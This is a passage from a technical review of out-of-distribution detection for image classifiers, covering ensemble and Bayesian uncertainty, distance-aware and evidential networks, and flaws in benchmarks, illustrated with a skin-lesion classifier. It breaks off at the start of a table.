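The same conflict appeared with real images. When Li and colleagues took the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike, the fit to ImageNet features worsened while detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Lee and colleagues had found the reverse on CIFAR-10, where Mahalanobis distance outperformed Euclidean distance. An image-generating diffusion model did reasonably well at detecting photographs from the species collection iNaturalist but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

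### Pretraining, other layers and easier inputs

Several findings count against the most pessimistic reading of this argument. The oracle experiment used only the final features, and a network may hold useful information in earlier layers. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) averaged confidence scores from several layers of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. This lowered average FPR@95 from 46% to 29% on one version of CLIP, without retraining or OOD examples. However, ordinary supervised vision transformers hardly benefited, and most clinical classifiers are more like them than like CLIP.

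Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on broader data usually improves detection, because a network that has to separate many kinds of things learns more features that could reveal a new kind. In Müller and Hein's results, one network trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes had an average FPR@95 of 36% with Mahalanobis++, while the same design pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21K had 19%. Part of such gains may come from networks having already seen the "unknown" classes. Li and colleagues observed a sudden jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images.

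Far-OOD detection often works. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with noise and other artificial images on each of three networks. The plain Mahalanobis score failed between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the network, and Mahalanobis++ failed none. On one pretrained network, Mahalanobis++ accepted only 1.3% of the iNaturalist images as in-distribution. Li and colleagues show that a classifier's training does not guarantee detection, but a score can still work well on many inputs that occur in practice.

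How much this helps depends on which unfamiliar inputs a system receives. The same network, with the same score and the same rule for setting the threshold, let through 47% of the images in SSB-hard, a dataset whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's. Psoriasis is closer to this case for a skin classifier that wasn't trained on it, because it resembles other skin conditions.

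## Scores from disagreement between models and from distance-aware training

Networks that fit the same training data about equally well may still disagree about a new image. One family of methods turns this disagreement into an OOD score. Another changes how a single network is trained so that its features or outputs respond more strongly to unfamiliar inputs.

### Several predictions for one image

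Bayesian statistics gives the idea of many plausible networks a precise form. The posterior distribution $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$ describes how plausible each setting of the network's weights $\theta$ is, given the training data $\mathcal{D}$. The ideal prediction averages over all the settings, weighted by plausibility:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

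A deep network can have millions of weights, so nobody can compute this integral exactly. Practical methods replace it with an average over a handful of networks, or members:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m$$

A deep ensemble consists of separate networks of the same design. The developer trains each one from different random starting weights, with the training images in a different order. Training a deep network can end in many different solutions, so these changes are usually enough to make the networks disagree on some inputs. The drawback is that an ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

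Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but with Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, pass the same image through the network many times, and treat each pass as the prediction of a different ensemble member. These members are thinned copies of one network, so they tend to resemble each other more than separately trained networks do.

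A Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It uses the curvature of the training loss to estimate how far each weight could move before the fit became noticeably worse. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights $\hat\theta$, narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, H^{-1})$$

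The curvature matrix $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so it is too large to store for a big network. Developers therefore simplify it or apply the method only to the last layer.

Averaging the members' predictions can hide useful information. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) drew 100 predictions from a Bayesian network for a photograph of an airplane. Most of them strongly favoured "automobile", one gave "airplane" a probability of about 34%, and the average prediction was "automobile". A useful score therefore has to depend on the spread of the predictions as well as their average.

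### Splitting the total uncertainty

The usual way to do this starts from entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

$$\mathcal{H}(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The entropy of the averaged prediction, called the predictive entropy, splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathcal{H}(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

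The expected entropy is the average uncertainty of the individual members. Subtracting it from the entropy of their averaged prediction gives the mutual information $\mathcal{I}$, which is positive only when the members disagree. It measures how much the true label of this image would reveal about which member is right.

Suppose two ensemble members classify a lesion as melanoma or nevus. One gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. Their average is 0.5 and 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each member's own prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats.

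| Predictions of the two members (melanoma, nevus) | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The total does not distinguish the first two rows, although more training images would help only in the first. The third row shows the dangerous case, in which both members confidently label a psoriasis patch as melanoma and every measure gives a low score. The method can therefore work only if members tend to disagree on unfamiliar images.

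### Whether disagreement grows away from the data

Ensemble members are usually expected to disagree far from the training data because the data constrain them only nearby. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a result that weakens this argument for ReLU networks. Hein and colleagues had shown that a single network becomes ever more confident as an input moves away along a straight line. Ulmer and Cinà extended the analysis to groups of networks, changing only one feature of the input at a time, such as a single measurement in a patient's record.

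As in Hein and colleagues' proof, the input eventually stays in one region, where each member's logits are linear and approach plus or minus infinity. The softmax then saturates, and the member's probabilities stop changing. Once every member has saturated, the variance between members, the predictive entropy and the mutual information also settle at fixed values, however much farther the input moves, because they are all computed from those probabilities.

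The proof assumes that in this outermost region every logit depends at least slightly on every feature. This fails, for example, where a boundary between two classes runs exactly parallel to one of the axes. Ulmer and Cinà found that the assumption failed for about 6% of the points in one of their plots. They left open whether the result holds for GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU that many newer networks use.

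The paper's subtitle says that uncertainty estimation with ReLU classifiers "fails at reliable OOD detection", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The theorem shows that the uncertainty becomes constant far from the data, but that constant could be high. For example, suppose two ensemble members have logit gaps between melanoma and nevus that grow as $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the distance from the data. If they favour different diagnoses, the mutual information rises from 0.21 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.67 at $\alpha = 5$ and approaches 0.693, the maximum for two members. If they favour the same diagnosis, it falls from 0.02 to 0.002 over the same range. The theorem covers both cases, so experiments are needed to find which is more common.

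Ulmer and Cinà plotted uncertainty on data forming two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Dropout and an ordinary ensemble produced large, open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were less pronounced for an anchored ensemble, which is trained to encourage its members to differ.

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, measured the effect more directly, using points in a plane from two overlapping classes. The chance of each class depended only on a point's distance from the centre. They trained each method on 250 to 10,000 points, most of them within about 30 units of the centre, then tested it at distances of 80 to 120 units and 700 to 1,000 units. An ensemble, a variant of it with a different loss, and Monte Carlo dropout were nearly always overconfident, giving one class a probability close to 1 with a standard deviation between members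 close to 0. The main exception was an ensemble whose members disagreed at one training size.

A Gaussian process, a statistical method whose prediction at any point depends on the training points nearby, was tested for comparison. It gave probabilities near 0.5 and high uncertainty at both distances. Since all the methods had the same data, this suggests that the ReLU networks caused the problem. Changing the networks' settings sometimes raised their uncertainty far from the training data, but those networks also classified familiar points worse. Replacing ReLU with a bounded function, tanh, helped only in some cases.

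Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from three artificial datasets. Their Gaussian process also failed when the two classes had identical distributions, with its uncertainty falling towards zero everywhere as training data accumulated. The experiment's results may not carry over to images, for the same reason that Hein and colleagues' theorem may not. But the experiment does show that ensembles and dropout do not guarantee disagreement far from the data.

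### Ensembles compared with larger networks

Ensembles nevertheless tend to be more uncertain on shifted images than on familiar ones, and many researchers have credited the diversity of their members. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this explanation. They used a split like the one above, but with variance in place of mutual information:

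$$\text{ensemble uncertainty} = \text{variance between members} + \text{average uncertainty of one member}$$

They trained ten ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. As expected, the variance between members was higher on shifted images. They then compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. If the variance responded to unfamiliarity itself, it should still have been higher on the shifted images. It was almost identical, with differences of a few percentage points at most or too small to be statistically significant.

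On these data, the members disagreed more about shifted images because each member was less sure about them. A developer could have learned much the same from each member's own uncertainty, without measuring disagreement. Abe and colleagues therefore advise caution in treating variance between members as epistemic uncertainty and the average member's uncertainty as aleatoric.

In a second experiment, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network of about the same accuracy. For each image, they measured how much each option improved on a single small network's Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. The ensemble and the wider network mostly improved on the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newly collected test set with the same ten classes, about as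 high as between two ensembles or between two single networks.

Ensembles also gave no extra protection against a drop in accuracy. Among single networks, accuracy on familiar images predicts accuracy on shifted ones quite well, and the ensembles followed the same trend. Neither mixing different network designs in one ensemble nor using Monte Carlo dropout changed this.

All the shifted datasets in these experiments contain the same classes as the training data. They include new photographs, photographs from another source, and blurred or otherwise corrupted copies. The results therefore apply to the nevus photographed with a phone, and less clearly to psoriasis. On an image from a new class, the members could each be confident but still disagree, and Abe and colleagues did not test whether this happens. They still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve a classifier, partly because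 it is not always easy to train a single larger network to match an ensemble.

### What happens as training data accumulate

Abe and colleagues blame the approximation. In a small problem where they could do exact Bayesian inference, variance was higher on unfamiliar inputs even after the same correction. A better approximation to the posterior might therefore produce a better detector.

Li and colleagues argue that even with perfect Bayesian inference, epistemic uncertainty would not measure the probability that an input is OOD. As ID data accumulate, fewer settings of the weights remain plausible. In the limit, the posterior collapses onto a single network and epistemic uncertainty disappears. But a network trained on ten million pictures of moles can still receive a picture of psoriasis, which is OOD.

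They illustrate the argument with a Laplace approximation on the last layer of an image classifier. They trained the layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. As they added training images, the posterior contracted and detection worsened until it was close to that of an ordinary network with one fixed set of weights.

This argument holds when the training data constrain every weight that matters, but they may not. Suppose a pretrained network has a unit that responds only to silvery scale, and none of the eight diagnoses in the skin dataset ever activates it. The unit then outputs zero on every training image, so more of these images would not constrain the weights that connect it to the logits. Those weights keep the spread they had before training, and a psoriasis patch would still make the members disagree. How far epistemic uncertainty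 collapses therefore depends on whether the familiar images already activate the features that would distinguish the unfamiliar ones. In Li and colleagues' dog experiment, the familiar images did activate them, since dogs and cats shared nearly all their features.

If more data make epistemic uncertainty less useful, it should be most useful when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested Bayesian networks with little training data, drawing 500 sets of weights from an approximate posterior for each score. The table gives the AUROC for MNIST and CIFAR-10, each averaged over four OOD datasets. For MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, the OOD datasets were clothing, printed letters, Japanese characters and handwritten characters from many alphabets. For CIFAR-10, they were house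 numbers, textures, scenes and photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. The two columns for an ordinary network use the entropy of its softmax probabilities and the nearest-neighbour distance between logits as scores.

| Training set | Ordinary network, entropy | Ordinary network, nearest neighbour | Bayesian, predictive entropy | Bayesian, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
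| MNIST, 500 images | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| MNIST, 5,000 images | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 images | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The MNIST results partly fit Li and colleagues' argument. The advantage of Bayesian predictive entropy over ordinary entropy shrank from 39 points with 500 training images to 16 with 5,000. But the Bayesian scores themselves improved with more data, whereas detection in the last-layer experiment got worse. Five thousand images is still a small training set, so the Bayesian scores could decline with larger ones.

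The advantage also depends heavily on which score the Bayesian scores are compared with. With 500 images, the ordinary network's entropy did worse than guessing, but a nearest-neighbour distance computed from the same network matched the Bayesian scores. The Bayesian network was also more accurate (92.6% against 84.2%), which may account for part of its lead. Accuracy does not explain all of it, because with 5,000 images the Bayesian scores were still ahead even though the two networks' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other.

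The CIFAR-10 row is probably closer to clinical practice, because both networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, as many medical classifiers do. The Bayesian treatment improved predictive entropy by less than a point, and mutual information was far worse than the entropy of an ordinary network. On textures, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance, while predictive entropy reached 0.97. The maximum logit, taken after averaging the logits of all the sampled networks, had the best average AUROC, 0.93.

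Raina and Schmah suspect that the cause is the prior, the distribution over weights assumed before training. They used a single Gaussian for each weight on CIFAR-10, centred on its pretrained value, and a more flexible mixture of two Gaussians on MNIST. The experiments also differed in network design, images and pretraining, so this explanation remains a conjecture. Whatever the cause, mutual information can be the worst of the available scores, even though it is the part of the uncertainty that should respond most specifically to missing knowledge.

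### Networks that keep track of distance

Distance-aware methods try to build the Gaussian process's useful behaviour into a single network. The obstacle is that ordinary training can map very different images to nearly the same features, as it did with the dogs and cats. These methods therefore encourage the feature map $\phi$ to preserve distances between inputs, within limits:

$$c_1 \|x - x'\| \le \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le c_2 \|x - x'\|$$

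The lower limit stops different inputs from collapsing onto the same features, and the upper limit stops tiny changes in the input from changing the features a lot.

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, or SNGP, caps how much each layer can stretch distances during training and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. Its uncertainty rises as features move away from those of the training images. The cap does not directly prevent layers from shrinking distances. SNGP relies on residual connections for that, which add a layer's input to its output, so distances are not guaranteed to be preserved in every network design.

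Deterministic uncertainty quantification, or DUQ, learns one centre for each class and scores an image by its distance to the nearest centre. During training, it penalises the network when its outputs change too much or too little in response to small changes in the input. This penalty adds computation to each training step. A single centre is also a poor summary of a class such as melanoma, which takes several visibly different forms.

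Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) limits stretching as SNGP does but keeps the ordinary softmax. After training, the developer fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. Low density indicates epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of the softmax indicates aleatoric uncertainty. DDU's density score is close to the Mahalanobis score but gives each class its own covariance matrix. This keeps nevi from determining the shape of the other classes' Gaussians, but it requires enough images of each class. The 253 vascular lesions in the ISIC training set, for example, are too few to determine a full covariance matrix for 512 features.

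The main objection to all three is that preserving distances between pixels may preserve the wrong differences. Two photographs of the same mole from different angles can differ more in their pixels than photographs of a mole and a patch of psoriasis taken in the same way. Manchingal cites a 2021 comparison in which Postels and colleagues found that regularising networks to preserve distances did not effectively improve OOD detection or calibration. Under distribution shift, the networks' uncertainty estimates were also less well calibrated than those of scalable Bayesian methods.

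Evidential networks change the output instead. For each of $K$ classes, the network produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$, which sets the parameters $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ of a Dirichlet distribution. This is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, so one network can represent both a best guess and how firm the guess is:

$$\bar p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k$$

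When the model outputs no evidence for any of the eight skin diagnoses, each has a probability of one in eight and the uncertainty $u$ is 1. When it outputs 72 units of evidence for nevus and none for the others, the probability of nevus is 91% and $u$ falls to 0.1. Training rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises evidence for the others.

This training uses only familiar images, so it does not determine how much evidence the network produces for an unfamiliar one. In Grefsrud and colleagues' tests, the evidential network's uncertainty was mostly close to zero far from the data. On familiar points, it increased as the training set grew, although epistemic uncertainty should decrease with more data. When the two classes were identical, the network correctly gave far-away points a probability of 0.5 but reported almost no uncertainty about that figure.

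Prior networks also output a Dirichlet distribution, but they train on OOD examples as well, with a flat distribution as the target. This directly addresses the missing constraint, but it makes the networks depend on the choice of OOD examples, as outlier exposure does.

### Telling missing data from noisy labels

Even with a reliable measure of epistemic uncertainty, a developer would not know what to do about it without knowing its cause. A network's prediction for an image may be uncertain because the training set has few images like it, or because the labels of similar images are unreliable. Unreliable labels add aleatoric uncertainty, but they also add epistemic uncertainty, since different labelling errors would have produced different weights. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, August 2026) proposes two estimators that together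 are meant to separate these causes.

Both use one trained network and treat it as approximately linear in its weights. Let $\phi(x)$ now be the list of numbers that describe how the network's output for $x$ changes with each weight. Let $F = \sum_i \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$ add up the same information over the training images, and let $F_\lambda = F + \lambda I$, where the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible. The first estimator, Ho, assumes the same noise variance $\hat\sigma^2$ everywhere:

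$$\text{Ho}(x) = \hat\sigma^2\, \phi(x)^\top F_\lambda^{-1} F F_\lambda^{-1} \phi(x)$$

It is high when the prediction for $x$ depends on weights that few training images constrain. The second estimator, HeC3, replaces the single noise level with an error $\hat u_i$ for each training image, which approximates how wrong the network would be about that image if it had trained on all the others:

$$\text{HeC3}(x) = \phi(x)^\top F_\lambda^{-1} \left( \sum_i \hat u_i^2\, \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top \right) F_\lambda^{-1} \phi(x)$$

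The ratio HeC3/Ho behaves roughly like a weighted average of these squared errors, with most weight on training images that the network treats as similar to $x$. A high ratio therefore suggests noisy labels near $x$. If both estimators are high but the ratio is ordinary, a shortage of data is the more likely cause.

To test this, Nodet and George grouped the classes of two simple image datasets into two broad categories, such as tops and bottoms for clothing. In one run they gave every pair of trousers a random label and removed all bags from the training set. They then measured how well each estimator picked out test images from the noisy or missing group. The table shows the AUROC averaged over five runs.

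| Group to detect | Dataset | Ho | HeC3 | HeC3/Ho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Noisy labels | MNIST (digits) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Missing from training | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Missing from training | MNIST (digits) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The ratio identified noisy labels almost perfectly. Missing groups were much harder to detect, and the Fashion-MNIST results for them varied by about 0.2 in either direction. This makes sense because the estimator can use the large errors that mislabelled training images leave, but it has no such errors to use when images are missing from the training set.

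The missing group still belonged to one of the two broad categories, so it had a correct label. In the skin classifier example, it resembles an unseen form of melanoma more than psoriasis. It also resembles the extreme case in the fairness claim, a group of people with no examples in the training data.

Nodet and George also checked whether the estimators could guide repairs. They corrected the noisy labels, continued training, and looked for test images whose predictions changed from wrong to right. The ratio identified these images with an AUROC of 0.94 on clothing and 0.91 on digits. When they added the missing images instead, HeC3 identified the improved predictions with an AUROC of 0.68 on clothing and 0.81 on digits.

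On CIFAR-10, the estimators took minutes to compute, while training an ensemble of ten vision transformers took hours. For failure detection, HeC3 reached an AUROC of 0.86 on a convolutional network and 0.75 on a transformer, compared with 0.88 and 0.80 for the ensemble of ten. However, the derivation applies to networks trained to minimise squared error, and Nodet and George have yet to derive equivalent estimators for the softmax classifiers that most medical systems use.

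## How detectors are benchmarked and why scores overstate performance

Most of the results so far come from one kind of test. A researcher trains a classifier on one dataset, which counts as ID, and scores that dataset's held-out test images alongside images from several other datasets, which count as OOD. The researcher computes an AUROC and an FPR@95 for each OOD dataset, and papers usually report the averages.

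This leaves many choices open. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) charted the datasets used in more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. Its benchmark, a larger successor to the 2022 *OpenOOD*, fixes the datasets, splits and code so that researchers can compare some 40 methods under the same conditions. The main pairings are as follows.

| ID dataset | Near OOD | Far OOD |
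|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

For the two CIFAR datasets, OOD datasets are labeled "near" or "far" based on what their images show. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so Zhang and colleagues assigned the labels based on how badly existing detectors did on each OOD dataset. Near-OOD images are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet partly because of how the labels were defined.

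No method was best on every dataset. ASH, which removes some of a network's feature values and rescales the rest, had the best far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet (0.957), but on CIFAR-10 it was well below the plain softmax score (0.785 versus 0.907). The nearest-neighbour score had the best near-OOD result of any post-hoc method on CIFAR-10 but fell below the softmax score on ImageNet.

The metrics can also mislead, because papers use the name FPR@95 for two different quantities, as Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. Some papers report the share of OOD images accepted as ID when 95% of ID images are accepted, which is the definition used in the earlier sections. Others set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD images and report the share of ID images flagged. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated a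 detector for which the first figure is 80% and the second is 46%. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports the second quantity because it treats OOD images as the positive class. That quantity requires a new threshold for each OOD dataset, whereas a clinic has to choose one threshold before it knows which OOD images it will receive.

### Problems with the test images

Some OOD datasets are too easy. Zhang and colleagues excluded LSUN-R and TIN-R, two sets of resized photographs on which Liang and colleagues had tested ODIN, because the images contain obvious artefacts. A score that responds only to the artefacts will do well on these sets even if it is useless for detecting new classes. Researchers still use such images. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that multiplies an existing score by a factor computed from the network's last feature maps. Its best average FPR@95 on CIFAR-10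 with a ResNet-18 is 13%, across six OOD datasets that include resized LSUN photographs.

Other datasets contain images that are not OOD at all. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) examined the OOD datasets commonly used with ImageNet in *In or Out?* and found that in some of them more than half the images showed an ImageNet class. The share was 59.5% for Places, a dataset of scenes, and 57.0% for Species, a dataset of living things. It was 41.6% for SSB-hard, which *OpenOOD v1.5* uses, and only 4.9% for OpenImage-O. They built NINCO as a replacement, with 5,879 images selected by hand.

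Contamination makes detectors look worse than they are, unlike the other problems in this area. If an "OOD" photograph actually shows an ImageNet dog, a detector that accepts it is right, but the benchmark counts an error. Suppose that a share $c$ of the OOD dataset is really ID and scores like other ID images, and that the detector accepts a share $F$ of the true OOD images. The measured figure is then

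$$\text{FPR@95}_{\text{measured}} = 0.95\,c + (1 - c)\,F$$

With $c = 0.416$, as in SSB-hard, the measured rate is 40% for a perfect detector and 86% for a poor one with $F = 0.8$. Contamination adds 40 points to the perfect detector's rate but only 6 to the poor one's, which narrows the gap between them from 80 points to 46. Müller and Hein's pretrained network let through 47% of SSB-hard, but by this calculation it may have been right to accept most of those images.

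*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a newer benchmark, reports that cleaning 11 older OOD datasets lowered the average FPR@95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. The drop was 25 points on Species but less than one point on a set of plant photographs.

The ID images cause an error in the opposite direction because, in the standard test, they come from the same source as the training images and so show no covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues ran a second version, called full-spectrum detection, in which the ID side also included corrupted photographs, pictures in other styles and a newly collected test set. All of these images show ImageNet classes, so a detector meant to flag new classes should accept them. Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten points for most scores, and from 0.76 to 0.61 for the softmax score.

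An out-of-distribution detector for skin images could flag every nevus photographed with a phone yet do well on the standard test, because the test contains no such pictures. Developers who want images from new equipment flagged would still need to know that a flag might mean a new camera instead of a new disease.

### Tuning on OOD data

Many detectors have settings that researchers often choose using OOD images. Liang and colleagues did this for ODIN, and Lee and colleagues fitted the layer weights of their multi-layer Mahalanobis score separately for each OOD dataset. *OpenOOD v1.5* reserves OOD validation images whose classes do not appear in the OOD test sets.

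Keeping training outliers and test images in separate classes may not prevent inflated scores if the images come from a similar source. For CIFAR-100, the benchmark's training outliers come from ImageNet classes that do not occur in Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. Outlier exposure has the best average near-OOD AUROC on this benchmark, 0.88. *AOE* (2026) reports separate results of 0.999 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.767 on CIFAR-10, so the average obscures a large difference between the two test sets. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high average to the resemblance between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet.

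Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of the gain from fitting a detector on OOD data remains when the OOD images come from a new source. They used 11 public ImageNet networks with five OOD datasets, and six CIFAR-100 architectures, each trained three times, with six OOD datasets. They split the ID test images and each OOD dataset into a fitting half and a testing half, and compared two protocols.

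In the within protocol, they fitted a detector on the first half of one OOD dataset, such as textures, and tested it on the second half. No image occurs in both halves, so memorising individual images does not help. In the hold-out protocol, they fitted the detector on the first halves of all the other OOD datasets and tested it on the same second half of the textures. The ID images were the same in both. If $w(t)$ is the AUROC on dataset $t$ under the within protocol and $h(t)$ is the AUROC under the hold-out protocol, the inflation over a set $T$ of OOD datasets is

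$$I = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \big( w(t) - h(t) \big)$$

The comparison needed a reference score that used no OOD data. Lee and Kang constructed one, VarRatio, from the Mahalanobis++ distances $d_c$ between an image and each class:

$$S(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \text{Var}_c\, d_c(x)$$

A familiar image is close to one class and far from the others, so its smallest distance is low and its distances vary widely. With three classes, distances of 2, 10 and 12 give a score of −2.2, while distances of 8, 10 and 12 give a higher score of 1.1, which indicates a less familiar image.

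The table shows the AUROC under the two protocols. The method in the third row is *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026), which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the smallest distance, with that multiple as the only tuned constant. The method in the fourth row fits a linear combination of 13 summary numbers, such as the smallest distance and the energy. The method in the last row fits a linear rule directly on the network's features.

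| What Lee and Kang fitted | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant, on a designated validation set | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| One constant, on the OOD dataset being tested | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| 13 summary numbers | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
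| All features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

Under the usual protocol, the linear fit on the features scores almost perfectly on ImageNet. On an OOD dataset it has not seen, it still beats the reference but loses most of its advantage. On CIFAR-100, it drops from the best result in the table to the worst, and does worse than no fit at all. The gap is larger at a fixed threshold. On the unseen dataset, FPR@95 rises from 5% to 35% for ImageNet and from 26% to 80% for CIFAR-100.

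The inflation depended on whether the fit could tell which class an image was near, and ordinary overfitting does not explain it. When Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary numbers but replaced the linear rule with ever larger networks, up to 540,000 parameters, the held-out AUROC barely moved, from 0.902 to 0.898. They also took the list of distances to all the classes, plus the length of the feature vector, and fitted one linear rule to the list in its original order and another to the list with the distances sorted by size. Sorting keeps the same numbers but hides which distance belongs to which class. Inflation on ImageNet was 8.3 points with the original order and 3.1 with the sorted one. On CIFAR-100 it was 16.8 and 6.8, and the original order did worse on all 17 networks.

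A detector for skin images tuned on psoriasis could fail in the same way. It might learn that psoriasis images tend to lie near one class, such as benign keratosis, and treat closeness to that class as a warning sign. It would then pass tests on new psoriasis images but miss an unfamiliar disease that lies nearer to melanoma.

For linear rules, Lee and Kang derived the loss from the geometry. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the average ID image to the average image of dataset $t$, measured in standard deviations. The within protocol lets the rule point straight along $\Delta_t$. The hold-out protocol makes it point along the average displacement of the other datasets, at an angle $\theta_t$ to $\Delta_t$. The separation lost is

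$$\|\Delta_t\|\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

The average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hide the class and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it. If the scores are bell-shaped and the displacement is 2 standard deviations, a within-protocol AUROC of 0.92 would fall to 0.90 for the first group and 0.72 for the second. Across 274 network-input combinations, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured loss.

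Choosing one constant on a designated validation set did not inflate scores on either benchmark. The test is slightly lenient because each validation set comes from a dataset that is also among the test sets, but the other test sets played no part in choosing the constant. Many published detectors choose only one or two constants, so subtracting seven points from every published AUROC would be wrong. The warning applies most to detectors that learn weights or directions from OOD examples.

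Lee and Kang also found that inflation fell as they fitted on more datasets. With the class distances in their original order, it fell from 13.7 points with one ImageNet OOD dataset to 8.3 with four, and was still falling. A developer with a large and varied collection of unfamiliar images might therefore see less inflation. They tested only linear rules and one type of network, so other ways of fitting could give different results.

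### Dependence on the network and its training

Researchers often test a new detector on a single network, typically a ResNet-50 trained with the original recipe. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in different ways. Some were trained on altered or blended images, some to resist deliberately misleading inputs, and others with newer recipes for higher accuracy. The type of OOD image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The match between detector and network accounted for another 21%, far more than the choice of either alone.

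Several of the strongest detectors did best, or nearly best, on the original network, so their published results are close to the best case. One of them, ReAct, clips unusually large feature values before computing the energy, and newer training recipes change the pattern of large values it depends on. Lee and Kang found that the best value of MahaVar's constant also varied with training. On one OOD dataset, it was 0.076 for one ResNet-50 and 0.007 for another that differed only in its training.

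A more accurate classifier is not necessarily better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Krumpl and colleagues found that detection improved with accuracy up to the original network's 76%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above 76%, the correlation was −0.08. They describe this as a decline, but a correlation this weak is better seen as showing little or no relationship between accuracy and detection in that range.

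A detector's rank also depends on the test sets. GRAM, a 2020 method that uses statistics from several layers, came second in Krumpl and colleagues' ranking across 56 networks. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, it was among the worst post-hoc methods on near-OOD ImageNet images, with an AUROC of 0.62. Krumpl and colleagues included handwritten digits, clothing and artificial images among their OOD inputs, which may explain part of the difference.

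In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 detection scores on a convolutional network trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer, using four datasets of small images and several training methods. They used CLIP to sort the out-of-distribution datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the in-distribution data. They then looked for groups of scores that were statistically tied for first place.

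| Task | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
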